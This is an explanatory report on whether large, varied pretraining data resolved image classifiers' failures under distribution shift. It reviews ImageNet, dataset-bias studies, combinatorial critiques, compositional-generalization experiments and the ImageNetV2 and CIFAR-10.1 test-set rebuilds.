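# Whether scale and diverse pretraining data fixed distribution-shift failures in image models

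## Distribution shift and what critics of dataset-trained vision predicted

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "king penguin" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they usually do best on pictures that resemble those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested or used on. A network trained on ordinary photographs is often less accurate on sketches, or on furniture seen from an odd angle.

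During the 2010s, several researchers argued that image models' failures under distribution shift were inherent to learning from datasets, and that larger datasets would not eliminate them. In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which did far better than earlier models on the standard tests of distribution shift. Whether larger, more varied datasets have proved the critics wrong depends on exactly what they predicted and what those tests measure.

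### How researchers train and score a classifier

A neural network turns the pixel values of an image into one score per category through a chain of layers, which are controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output for each labelled image with the correct label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers then run the network on a test set of images that were not used in training and count the correct answers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring category is correct. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct category is not among the five highest-scoring ones. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes top-5 error as the main criterion of the yearly ImageNet contest.

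Most of this work relies on the ImageNet dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into a hierarchy, and entered them into several image search engines, in English and in translation. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked whether each picture showed the thing named. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The challenge used 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels stayed hidden. Researchers commonly use "ImageNet" to mean this smaller set, and many report accuracy on its validation images.

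According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

A test-set score estimates a classifier's error only on images from the same source as the test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Let D be the process that produces labeled images, and let L(f, D) be the probability that a classifier f mislabels an image drawn from D. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so researchers draw a test set S from D and report L(f, S), the fraction of S that f mislabels. If S is a random sample and f was developed without using it, the two quantities differ only by chance. For 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval on accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. This guarantee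 applies only to D, so for a second process D′, L(f, D′) can take any value.

The organizers of the ImageNet contest collected their extra images by the original ImageNet procedure and split them at random into the validation and test sets. Any bias from the search engines, photographers or labellers therefore appears in both the training and test images. Torralba and Efros (2011) report in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that when they searched Google's images for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. A test set drawn at random from those results could not show whether a classifier recognizes a mug with its handle on the left.

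Researchers therefore report both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The first is the share of correct answers on images like those in the reference dataset, which in this report is usually ImageNet. The second is the share of correct answers on images that differ systematically from that dataset.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

Few tasks come with a million labelled images, so developers often pretrain a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) describes an early success of this method. Deep networks at first failed at object detection on PASCAL, an older benchmark almost 100 times smaller than ImageNet, presumably because it had too little data. They succeeded once researchers started from the parameters of a network trained on ImageNet.

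Zero-shot classification skips the second stage. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. To classify a picture, a user writes the name of each category, and the model selects the name that best matches the picture. The model isn't trained on labelled examples of the task, though its pretraining data may well contain many pictures of the same things in the same style.

### The shifted test sets

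Six test sets recur in the evidence on ImageNet models. Five contain natural shifts, which come from how people collected the unmodified images. The sixth, ImageNet-C, contains synthetic shifts, made by altering images with software.

| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs, gathered and labelled by repeating ImageNet's own procedure as closely as possible |
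| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 categories |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions of ImageNet objects, among them paintings, cartoons and sculptures |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs, selected because an ImageNet-trained network misclassified them |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of household objects, commissioned with varied backgrounds, rotations and camera angles |
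| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions |

The sets differ in how far they depart from ImageNet and in how independent of it they are. ImageNet-C reuses ImageNet's validation photographs, whereas *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) notes that the ImageNet-Sketch images were collected independently of them. ImageNet-A was built by searching for failures, so a low score on it does not estimate how often a model fails on ordinary pictures.

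### Six predictions

Most of the predictions that these tests address come from three works. Torralba and Efros wrote theirs in 2011, the year before deep networks (neural networks with many layers) won the ImageNet contest. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns about deep networks from a cognitive science perspective. Yuille and Liu, two vision researchers, published their opinion paper the same year.

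1. **Gains on a benchmark are partly the product of tuning to its test set.** This one does not belong to the critics in particular. Recht and colleagues described it in 2019 as the conventional wisdom about why accuracy drops on new images, and built ImageNetV2 to check it.
2. **Accuracy falls sharply outside the dataset.** Torralba and Efros measured such falls in 2011. Marcus, and Yuille and Liu, held in 2018 that deep networks still suffered from them.
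3. **Models lean on backgrounds.** Yuille and Liu (2018) called over-sensitivity to context a more serious challenge than adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors.
4. **Models fail on rare viewpoints.** Yuille and Liu (2018) again, with an experiment on a sofa.
5. **No training set can be large enough.** Yuille and Liu (2018) argued that the possible combinations of objects, viewpoints and surroundings outrun any dataset.
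6. **No finite test set can certify a system.** Yuille and Liu (2018) drew this from the same argument.

### Torralba and Efros on dataset bias

In their 2011 study, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this accuracy was expected, because some datasets contained street scenes and others single objects. So they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for chance. The car pictures also differed between datasets, with mostly side views in Caltech-101 and many racing cars in ImageNet.

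They then measured how much such differences reduced performance. For each of six datasets, they trained a classifier on 500 images with cars and 2,000 without to find images containing a car, and tested it on all six. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them; 100 is perfect.

| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Mean over the other five |
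|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The average score fell by about half, but comparing one classifier's scores across test sets mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test images. When Torralba and Efros ran the same experiment with people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other datasets, because some of the other test sets were easier. A cleaner comparison holds the test images fixed. On ImageNet's cars, training on ImageNet gave 57.4, while training on one of the other datasets gave 29.4 on average, so using the same dataset for training and testing did help. It didn't always help, since on PASCAL's cars the ImageNet-trained classifier scored 36.0, slightly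 above the 35.2 of the classifier trained on PASCAL.

Torralba and Efros also estimated how much training data from another dataset is worth. In the car detection task, where the classifier must also locate the car, one LabelMe image was by their estimate worth 0.26 of a PASCAL image for performance on PASCAL. Performance grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take some 50,000 LabelMe examples. Data from another dataset helped very little per image, but the curves showed no sign of flattening out.

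These results come from hand-designed image features and at most a few thousand training images, so they cannot show how a deep network would perform with a thousand times as much data. Torralba and Efros found that the newer datasets, including ImageNet, "fared comparatively well", and they suggested drawing images from many sources, or starting with a large unannotated collection and labelling it afterwards. They thought organizers could greatly reduce tuning to the test set, which they called "creeping overfitting", by changing the test set regularly or by withholding it and limiting the number of attempts. They also complained that virtually nobody published results across datasets, but later listed on the project's web page several such studies that they had not known about.

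### Marcus on the space around the training data

Marcus argued that neural networks generalize by interpolating between known examples and do badly when they have to extrapolate beyond them. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks handled the even numbers from training and some new even ones, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, a network answered 14. Adding layers did not help. Marcus thought that the deep networks of 2018 had the same defect, performing well near the core of their training data and breaking down towards the periphery.

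For vision, Marcus relied mostly on other people's findings. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and two colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have difficulty with novel viewpoints. The remedies they foresaw were to replicate the network's feature detectors exponentially or to enlarge the labelled training set "in a similarly exponential way". Marcus also stressed that engineers cannot guarantee how a trained network will behave on data unlike its training data.

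He conceded that deep learning is a valuable tool for perceptual classification where vast amounts of data are available, and that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else. He also noted that training data can be broadened artificially, by shifting or recolouring images, and that this works better in vision than in language. His claim therefore depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data. If a model has trained on millions of sketches, its success on ImageNet-Sketch does not contradict him, because sketches are no longer on the periphery of its training data. That success is evidence against a different belief, that nobody could collect data broad enough to cover such images.

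Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Many machine-learning researchers tried the smaller change of designing training algorithms to learn whatever stays constant across several different datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks. The simplest method, which minimizes the average error over all the training images, reached state-of-the-art accuracy when they implemented it carefully. Because more complex algorithms had offered little improvement over it, changing the training data looked more promising.

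### Yuille and Liu on context, viewpoint and size

Yuille and Liu used examples from specific images, unlike Marcus, who argued from networks in general. Fish were easy to detect in Caltech-101 because only fish appeared against water. In another example, researchers edited a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and the network then labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu's explanation was that any dataset shows an object in a limited number of settings, so a network learns to expect the setting along with the object. Torralba and Efros had raised the same worry about boats, which nearly always appear on water, and had proposed addressing it with many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats.

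The evidence on viewpoint came from computer-generated scenes, in which researchers moved the camera around a sofa and changed nothing else. From one direction, a standard detection network scored a perfect average precision of 1.0 with the camera raised 30 degrees, but 0.1 with it raised 60 degrees. Differences between rendered scenes and photographs cannot explain the drop, since the rendering was the same in both cases. However, this result comes from a single sofa, and Yuille and Liu conjectured, rather than showed, that the drop was linked to viewpoints missing from the training data.

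Their largest claim, that images combine too many independent factors for any dataset to cover, rests on a counting argument. They applied this argument to testing as well as training. The usual test score is an average over a random sample, so rare events barely affect it. They observed that datasets for self-driving cars almost never include a baby sitting in the road. They proposed that testers search deliberately for the worst cases, as engineers do with aircraft.

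Yuille and Liu hedged these claims more than later summaries might suggest. They wrote of deep networks "in their current forms" and said that datasets "may never be large enough". They thought none of the problems was necessarily a deal-breaker, and that larger datasets had already reduced the biases of the early ones. They also complained that people had confidently told them deep networks could never do things the networks already did. They expected great success on medical images because the surroundings vary so little. The pancreas, for example, always lies close to the duodenum. But medical images can vary even when the anatomy doesn't, and by 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could cite several studies in which systems trained on one hospital's data did not generalize to other hospitals.

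## The argument that no dataset can cover the combinations of the visual world

Yuille and Liu argued that no training set can be large enough, because every additional way in which images can vary multiplies the number of possible images. They called this the combinatorial explosion, and in the 2021 journal version of their paper, they still thought deep networks in their current form were unlikely to overcome it. Later work has weakened their conclusion about training sets, but most of their conclusion about testing still holds.

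### From 13 settings to 10^39 images

Yuille and Liu count the images that a computer graphics program could make of a single object. In their example, the program has 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and surface texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can produce 1,000^13, or 10^39, different images. They estimate that this is about 10^30 times as many as any existing dataset contained. It is also far more than anyone could look at, since a person who takes in 30 images a second sees roughly 10^9 in a year.

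Real scenes multiply the number further. They can contain many objects in many arrangements, any object can appear in unusual surroundings, and objects can hide parts of one another, which is called occlusion. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which Yuille co-authored, had already made a similar argument about occlusion, pointing out that the number of ways to cover an object grows exponentially. Its experiments used cars with 39 marked parts. If each part can be visible or hidden, one car has 2^39 patterns of occlusion, about 550 billion. The true number is smaller because real occluders cover neighbouring parts together, but each further occluder multiplies it again.

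Yuille and Liu argued that a random sample is adequate for training and testing only if it is large enough to represent its source, and that a billion images are too small a fraction of the 10^39 possible ones to do so. They concluded that a network trained on such a sample will meet combinations it has no basis for handling, and that testing on such a sample cannot show whether the network handles them.

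They exempted medical images from the argument and were most concerned with unconstrained settings, particularly video of people interacting with the world.

### Compositional models as a remedy for training

People cope with the same combinatorial explosion, although they see only about a billion images a year. Yuille and Liu took this as evidence that a different kind of model, a compositional one, could succeed. A compositional model represents an object as an arrangement of parts, and each part as an arrangement of smaller parts, with rules for how they fit together. Someone who knows the letters of the alphabet, and knows that one letter can cover part of another, can read a jumble of letters that nobody has drawn before. Yuille and Liu hoped that a model could likewise learn parts and rules from a limited number of images and apply them to unlimited combinations.

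They pointed to CAPTCHAs, the distorted and overlapping letters that websites use to tell people from programs. A compositional model published in 2017 read them well, but deep networks did much worse.

Wang and colleagues tried the approach on photographs of vehicles. They grouped the internal responses of a network trained on ImageNet into recurring patterns, which they called visual concepts. In their model, these patterns vote on where a wheel or a headlight is. They tested it by pasting cut-outs of other objects over the vehicles, covering 20% to 80% of each one. Neither the voting model nor the deep networks they compared it with had trained on covered vehicles, and the voting model did better when the covered area was large. But the voting model's patterns came from a deep network, so the result is stronger evidence for adding structure to learned features than for abandoning deep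 networks.

Yuille and Liu admitted that compositional models are hard to learn. Researchers disagree even about what the rules for combining parts should look like, and attempts to learn dictionaries of parts from simple edges had achieved only limited success.

### Why 10^39 images need not require 10^39 examples

The number of possible inputs does not by itself determine how many examples a learner needs. If a taxi fare is a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre, the fares for two journeys of different lengths are enough to work out the fare for any other. The standard results in learning theory, the probably approximately correct (PAC) theorems, relate the number of examples to the range of hypotheses the learner can consider, not to the number of possible inputs. Yuille and Liu discussed these theorems but complained that theorists had never directly addressed whether a dataset is large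 enough to represent its source.

A similar saving is possible for images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector, from which its last layer picks a category. This vector is the network's representation of the image. Suppose that the representation is always a sum of one vector for each factor, where a factor is anything that varies, such as colour or camera height. For 13 factors with values c1 to c13, this means

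z(c1, …, c13) = u1(c1) + u2(c2) + … + u13(c13).

With colour and shape as the only factors, the vector for a blue circle must then equal the vector for a blue square plus the vector for a red circle minus the vector for a red square. The vectors for three combinations therefore determine the fourth, so a classifier can label blue circles correctly without being trained on any.

For 13 factors, one can start from a single reference image and change one factor at a time. Each factor has 999 values besides its reference value, so this takes 13 × 999 + 1 = 12,988 combinations. Adding and subtracting their vectors gives the vectors for all 10^39 combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give the general formula, 1 + m(n − 1) combinations for m factors with n values each, and credit the result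 to Mahajan and colleagues. The ImageNet challenge has about 100 times as many training images as the 12,988 combinations needed in this example.

The saving depends on the factors not interacting. In an additive representation, moving the lamp changes the vector by the same amount whatever the object's shape and wherever the camera stands. In photographs, moving the lamp moves the shadows, and the shadows depend on the shape. If every pair of factors can have an effect of its own, each of the 78 pairs adds 999 × 999 unknown vectors. The total rises steeply as larger groups of factors interact:

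| Largest group of factors that interact | Unknown vectors for 13 factors of 1,000 values |
|---|---|
| None (purely additive) | 12,988 |
| Two | About 78 million |
| Three | About 285 billion |
| All 13 | 10^39 |

A dataset of several hundred million web images exceeds the second figure but falls far short of the third. The totals are calculated as if all values were unrelated. This overstates the problem for factors such as camera angle, because a network can often interpolate between neighbouring angles. But people photograph some combinations more often than others, so a dataset with more images than the table requires can still lack most of the combinations.

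Occlusion is a severe form of interaction. The parts of a car that remain visible behind a tree depend on the shapes and positions of both objects and on the position of the camera. A plain sum of vectors also doesn't record which property belongs to which object. The vectors for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" have the same sum for a red cube beside a blue sphere as for a blue cube beside a red sphere. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a single list of factor values cannot capture how attributes attach to objects or how objects relate in space.

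The number 12,988 also depends on the assumption that the network's representation is already additive, including for combinations the network has never seen. Given that assumption, 12,988 combinations are enough to determine the vectors. The number does not measure how much data a network needs before its representation becomes additive.

### More images compared with more combinations

The same three researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, studied that question a year earlier in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained networks from scratch on simple images and controlled which combinations of attributes appeared in training. Compositional generalization is the ability to recognize combinations of attributes that appeared in training separately but not together.

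In each experiment, the images had two labelled factors, such as the digit and its colour, with n values each. The training set contained exactly k of the n × n possible combinations for each value, so every value appeared equally often. The remaining combinations formed the test set. Unlabelled properties such as position varied freely, so the researchers could add images without adding combinations. Most of the images were computer-generated, including flat shapes, coloured handwritten digits, solid objects in a room and rendered animals against various backgrounds.

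The network, usually a standard 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, had to name the values of both factors. For each run, the researchers chose the version of the network that scored best on the test combinations, which made the task easier. This makes the failures stronger evidence, but it may overstate the successes.

When each factor had three values and the networks trained on two combinations for each value, they were almost perfect on those combinations and much worse on the others. Accuracy on coloured digits fell by about 78%. In every dataset, though, the networks still recognized at least one factor fairly well. In one set of abstract shapes, for example, accuracy on orientation fell by only 3%.

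Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of training images up to fourfold, to as many as 120,000 on some datasets, while keeping the combinations the same. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. The test's design partly explains this result. Each value of one factor appeared with only one value of the other, so if every red object was a square, a network could get both labels right from colour alone, and more red squares could not correct it. Their experiment on MPI3D, a set of real photographs of objects, is better evidence because each value appeared in two combinations and additional images still did not help.

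**Variety.** Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when the researchers showed more combinations for each value. It also rose when they gave each factor more values. The clearest comparisons hold the number of training images at 60,000 and change only the share of combinations:

| Images | Network | Combinations seen per value | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 4 of 10 | 66.0% |
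| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 8 of 10 | 95.1% |
| Coloured digits | Vision transformer | 4 of 10 | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | Vision transformer | 8 of 10 | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | ResNet-50 | 13 of 14 | 80.1% |
| Abstract shapes | Vision transformer | 13 of 14 | 66.0% |

A vision transformer is a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the abstract shapes, a transformer trained on 120,000 images scored 57.3%, lower than one trained on 60,000. Even the ResNet-50 was wrong on about a fifth of these shapes, although the training set left out only one combination for each value.

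### When additive structure appears

Uselis and colleagues also examined the networks' representations, using images of every combination. They first checked whether a simple classifier, trained on all the combinations, could predict each factor from the representation. They then measured how closely the representation of each combination matched a sum of one vector per factor value. They used R², the share of the variation in the representations that the sums account for, which equals 1 when the representations are perfectly additive.

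When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, the classifier identified the factors with less than 80% accuracy, and the network did no better than chance on unseen combinations. When coverage was between 25% and 75%, the factors became fully readable, and the networks got 60% to 80% of the unseen combinations right. R² exceeded 0.8 only when coverage was above 75%, and accuracy on unseen combinations then passed 90% on most of the datasets. A representation can therefore contain all the necessary information but arrange it in a way that keeps a classifier trained on some combinations from working on the rest.

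They proved that if the representation is exactly additive in two factors, such as colour and shape, and the vectors for the different values are as independent of one another as possible, then two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that is right on every other combination. Each observed combination gives an equation of the form "colour vector plus shape vector equals this combination's average". With n colours and n shapes, there are 2n equations and 2n unknown vectors. One equation is redundant, because adding a constant to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. They removed that freedom by measuring the vectors from their average. Solving the equations gives the vector for each value, and adding these gives the vectors for unseen combinations.

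The independence condition requires longer representations as the number of values per factor grows. Two factors with 1,000 values each would need a representation of at least 1,999 numbers, and the 13-factor case would need 12,988. Uselis and colleagues recognized that the condition can fail for this reason and expected that future work could relax it. In 2026 they showed that representations can in principle be much shorter, because the minimum length that lets linear classifiers tell all combinations apart depends on the number of factors, not the number of values.

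These results partly support Yuille and Liu, because a representation that makes a few combinations sufficient emerged only after the network had trained on most of them, and nobody could collect three quarters of 10^39 combinations. But the 75% threshold comes from grids with at most a few dozen values per factor, and it may not hold for larger ones. When the researchers added values while keeping the number of training combinations per value constant, accuracy on unseen combinations rose, even though the networks saw a smaller share of the grid. It is unknown how far that trend continues. It is also unknown whether it holds with many factors, because the 2025 experiments used only two labelled factors at a time.

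### What pretraining on large datasets adds

Large pretrained models might have acquired additive structure from the variety of their training images. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and versions of DINO, a family of models trained on images without labels or captions. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

In one test, they assumed that each model's representation was additive, estimated the vector for every value from just two combinations, and used these vectors to classify unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor. CLIP was strongest on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, scale and orientation. An exactly additive representation would have given perfect accuracy, which no model achieved.

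In another test, they kept each model fixed and trained a small classifier on its representations of the seen combinations. They used both a linear classifier and a small neural network. The results on unseen combinations of the abstract shapes were:

| Pretrained model | Linear, 25% of combinations seen | Small network, 25% seen | Linear, 93% seen | Small network, 93% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
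| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59% | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| DINO, large transformer | 68% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 61% | 64% | 76% | 84% |

Across the datasets, every pretrained model did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all of them still improved as the classifier saw more combinations. CLIP's advantage was small on these shapes. With nearly complete coverage, it reached 84%, compared with 80.1% for the ResNet-50, though the ResNet-50 could adjust all its parameters to the shapes and CLIP could not. Some of CLIP's errors probably have little to do with combinations, since CLIP may not have learned from its pretraining to tell apart abstract outlines that rarely occur in web photographs.

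The training data offer one explanation for the partial success. Uselis and colleagues counted how often nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that most pairs never do. Rare or missing combinations include "tiny seat" and "melted apple". The count understates the variety of the images, because captions mention only some of what a picture shows, and a photograph of a tiny seat may well have a caption without the word "tiny". But the count does show how unevenly the captions, which CLIP-style models learn from, cover ordinary combinations of words.

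### The 2026 follow-up

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues asked what a representation must be like if a model handles every unseen combination. They required that a linear classifier trained on any permitted selection of combinations be right about all the others, and that its predicted probabilities be the same whichever selection it was trained on. For factors with two values each, and for the usual method of training such classifiers, they proved that the representation must be additive and that different factors must change it in directions at right angles to one another.

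At least under these conditions, then, generalization requires additivity. But the conditions are strict, and a model could generalize well for most purposes without meeting them. Real classifiers need only be approximately consistent from one training set to another, and the proof treats the representation as fixed, whereas in practice a network learns it from a single dataset.

The researchers then measured how much of the relevant variation in existing models' representations can be explained by sums of separate vectors. They tested versions of CLIP and DINO, along with SigLIP, a model family that, like CLIP, learns from images and captions. The sums explained roughly half of the variation in the pretrained models, with R² between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different factors were also closer to perpendicular than in an untrained network.

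Models with higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations, both with trained classifiers and in zero-shot tests. The comparison used existing models that also differ in size and training data, so it does not show that additive structure caused the better accuracy. The results suggest that pretraining moves models towards the kind of representation that would defeat the counting argument, but leaves them well short of it.

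### Whether the testing argument survives

Additive structure would also help with testing. If a tester knew that a network's representation was exactly additive, checking 12,988 combinations would show how it handles all 10^39. Yuille and Liu made a similar point about compositional models, whose explicit structure lets engineers work out where they will fail. But the measured models are only partly additive, so a tester cannot assume that results on the tested combinations extend to the rest, even if the network does generalize well from limited data.

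Despite the combinatorial explosion, random samples can still measure a classifier's average accuracy on a fixed source. As Recht and colleagues' calculation implies, 10,000 random images give that average to within about one percentage point, whether the source can produce a million images or 10^39. Yuille and Liu overstated their case if they meant otherwise.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare failures. Suppose a network always fails in a situation that occurs in one of every million images. A random test set of 50,000 images has about a 5% chance of containing at least one example, and a tester would need about three million images for a 95% chance.

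A conventional test set, drawn at random from the same combinations as the training set, can also hide how models differ on unfamiliar combinations. In the 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues, the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer both scored about 99.7% on combinations they had trained on, but 80.1% and 66.0%, respectively, on unseen combinations of abstract shapes.

An ordinary test estimates a model's average error over images from a source. Yuille and Liu proposed searching instead for the worst case, the largest error within a chosen set of conditions. They compared this to game theory, with the tester as an opponent who picks the images. They thought it was better suited to tasks where a single failure can be disastrous, such as driving or cancer diagnosis.

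In stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, researchers had identified shiny and textureless surfaces as hazards, so they could use computer graphics to vary each hazard and see which algorithms still worked. For most visual tasks, nobody has a short list of hazards. Yuille and Liu proposed that testers instead make larger changes to a scene, such as adding an object in front of another or altering its material, as long as people could still recognize what the scene showed. Yuille later used the name "adversarial examiner" for a test that adapts its choice of images to search for a system's weaknesses.

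The outcome of such a search depends heavily on which changes the tester allows. If the tester allows a very broad set, every system fails on some of them, and Yuille and Liu themselves noted that adversarial attacks can succeed against any vision algorithm. A worst-case score also doesn't measure how often the failure would happen in use, so a developer still needs estimates from ordinary images. Rendered scenes have to resemble real ones closely enough that a model's failures on them carry over to real images.

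Worst-case tests can show that a system is unsafe much more easily than they can show that it is safe, because a search that finds no failure may have missed one. Trying every pair of changes to the 13 settings would take about 78 million images, and trying every group of three would take about 285 billion. Both searches could still miss a failure that needs four unusual conditions at once. Yuille and Liu's prediction that no finite test set can certify a system therefore still stands for any network whose structure the tester does not know.

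## Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade comparing models on the same ImageNet validation images and keeping whatever scored best. Some of the reported progress might therefore apply only to those images (prediction 1). Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, and running existing models on them. They closely copied the original collection procedures, so their test sets also measure how models handle a very small natural shift.

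### Collecting the new images

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers selected them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web images filed under about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their nouns because a class can contain an unusual mix of them. For example, the most common noun among the airplanes is "stealth bomber". They then took unused images from the 25 most common nouns in each class, matching CIFAR-10's proportions. One author took the role of the original student labellers and chose about 9,000 candidates, which another author reviewed. After removing near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, they had a test set of 2,000 images, called CIFAR-10.1.

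"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reproduced the ImageNet validation set, almost all of which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It used photos uploaded soon after the original collection period, because things like cars and mobile phones had changed over the decade.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images with the definition of one class, and selected the images that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation images, so the researchers could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each class of the original set. They drew ten new images per class to match that distribution and removed any incorrect ones by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

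### Three parts of a drop in accuracy

Let S be the old test set, drawn from a source D, and S′ the new one, drawn from a source D′. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts:

L(f, S) − L(f, S′) = [L(f, S) − L(f, D)] + [L(f, D) − L(f, D′)] + [L(f, D′) − L(f, S′)].

Because L measures error, a drop in accuracy makes the left side negative. The three brackets are:

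- the adaptivity gap, which is how far tuning to S has pushed a model's error on S below its error on the source as a whole;
- the distribution gap, which is the effect of any systematic difference between D and D′;
- the generalization gap, which is the luck of the draw in choosing S′.

Nobody had used the new test set, S′, to develop the models, so the generalization gap is ordinary sampling error, which is small for test sets of this size.

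The adaptivity and distribution gaps can't be separated for a single model, because nobody knows L(f, D). Comparing many models helps, since newer models come after more rounds of tuning to S. If tuning had produced much of the progress, newer models would improve more on the old test set than on the new one. A plot of accuracy on the new test set against accuracy on the old one would flatten at high accuracies.

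### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every model lost accuracy. The drops were 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on the old set) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
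| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |

For the best ImageNet model, top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, though. PNASNet slipped from first to third on ImageNet, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th. Straight lines summarize the results well, with accuracy in percent:

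- ImageNet: acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: acc_new = 1.69 · acc_orig − 72.7

For ResNet-152, the ImageNet linear fit predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the model scored 67.0%. The slopes for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are both greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Heavy overfitting to the old test set would have produced slopes below 1.

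Recht and colleagues took the slopes to mean that better models are more robust, but this depends on the scale. They found that the lines fit better after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To illustrate how such lines could arise, they gave each model a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and set the chance of a correct answer to Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

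Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A new test set changes only the mean μ and spread σ of image difficulty, so a model's probit accuracy on one set is a linear function of its probit accuracy on the other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. In percentage points, the drop is smaller for models close to 100%, where the cumulative normal curve flattens.

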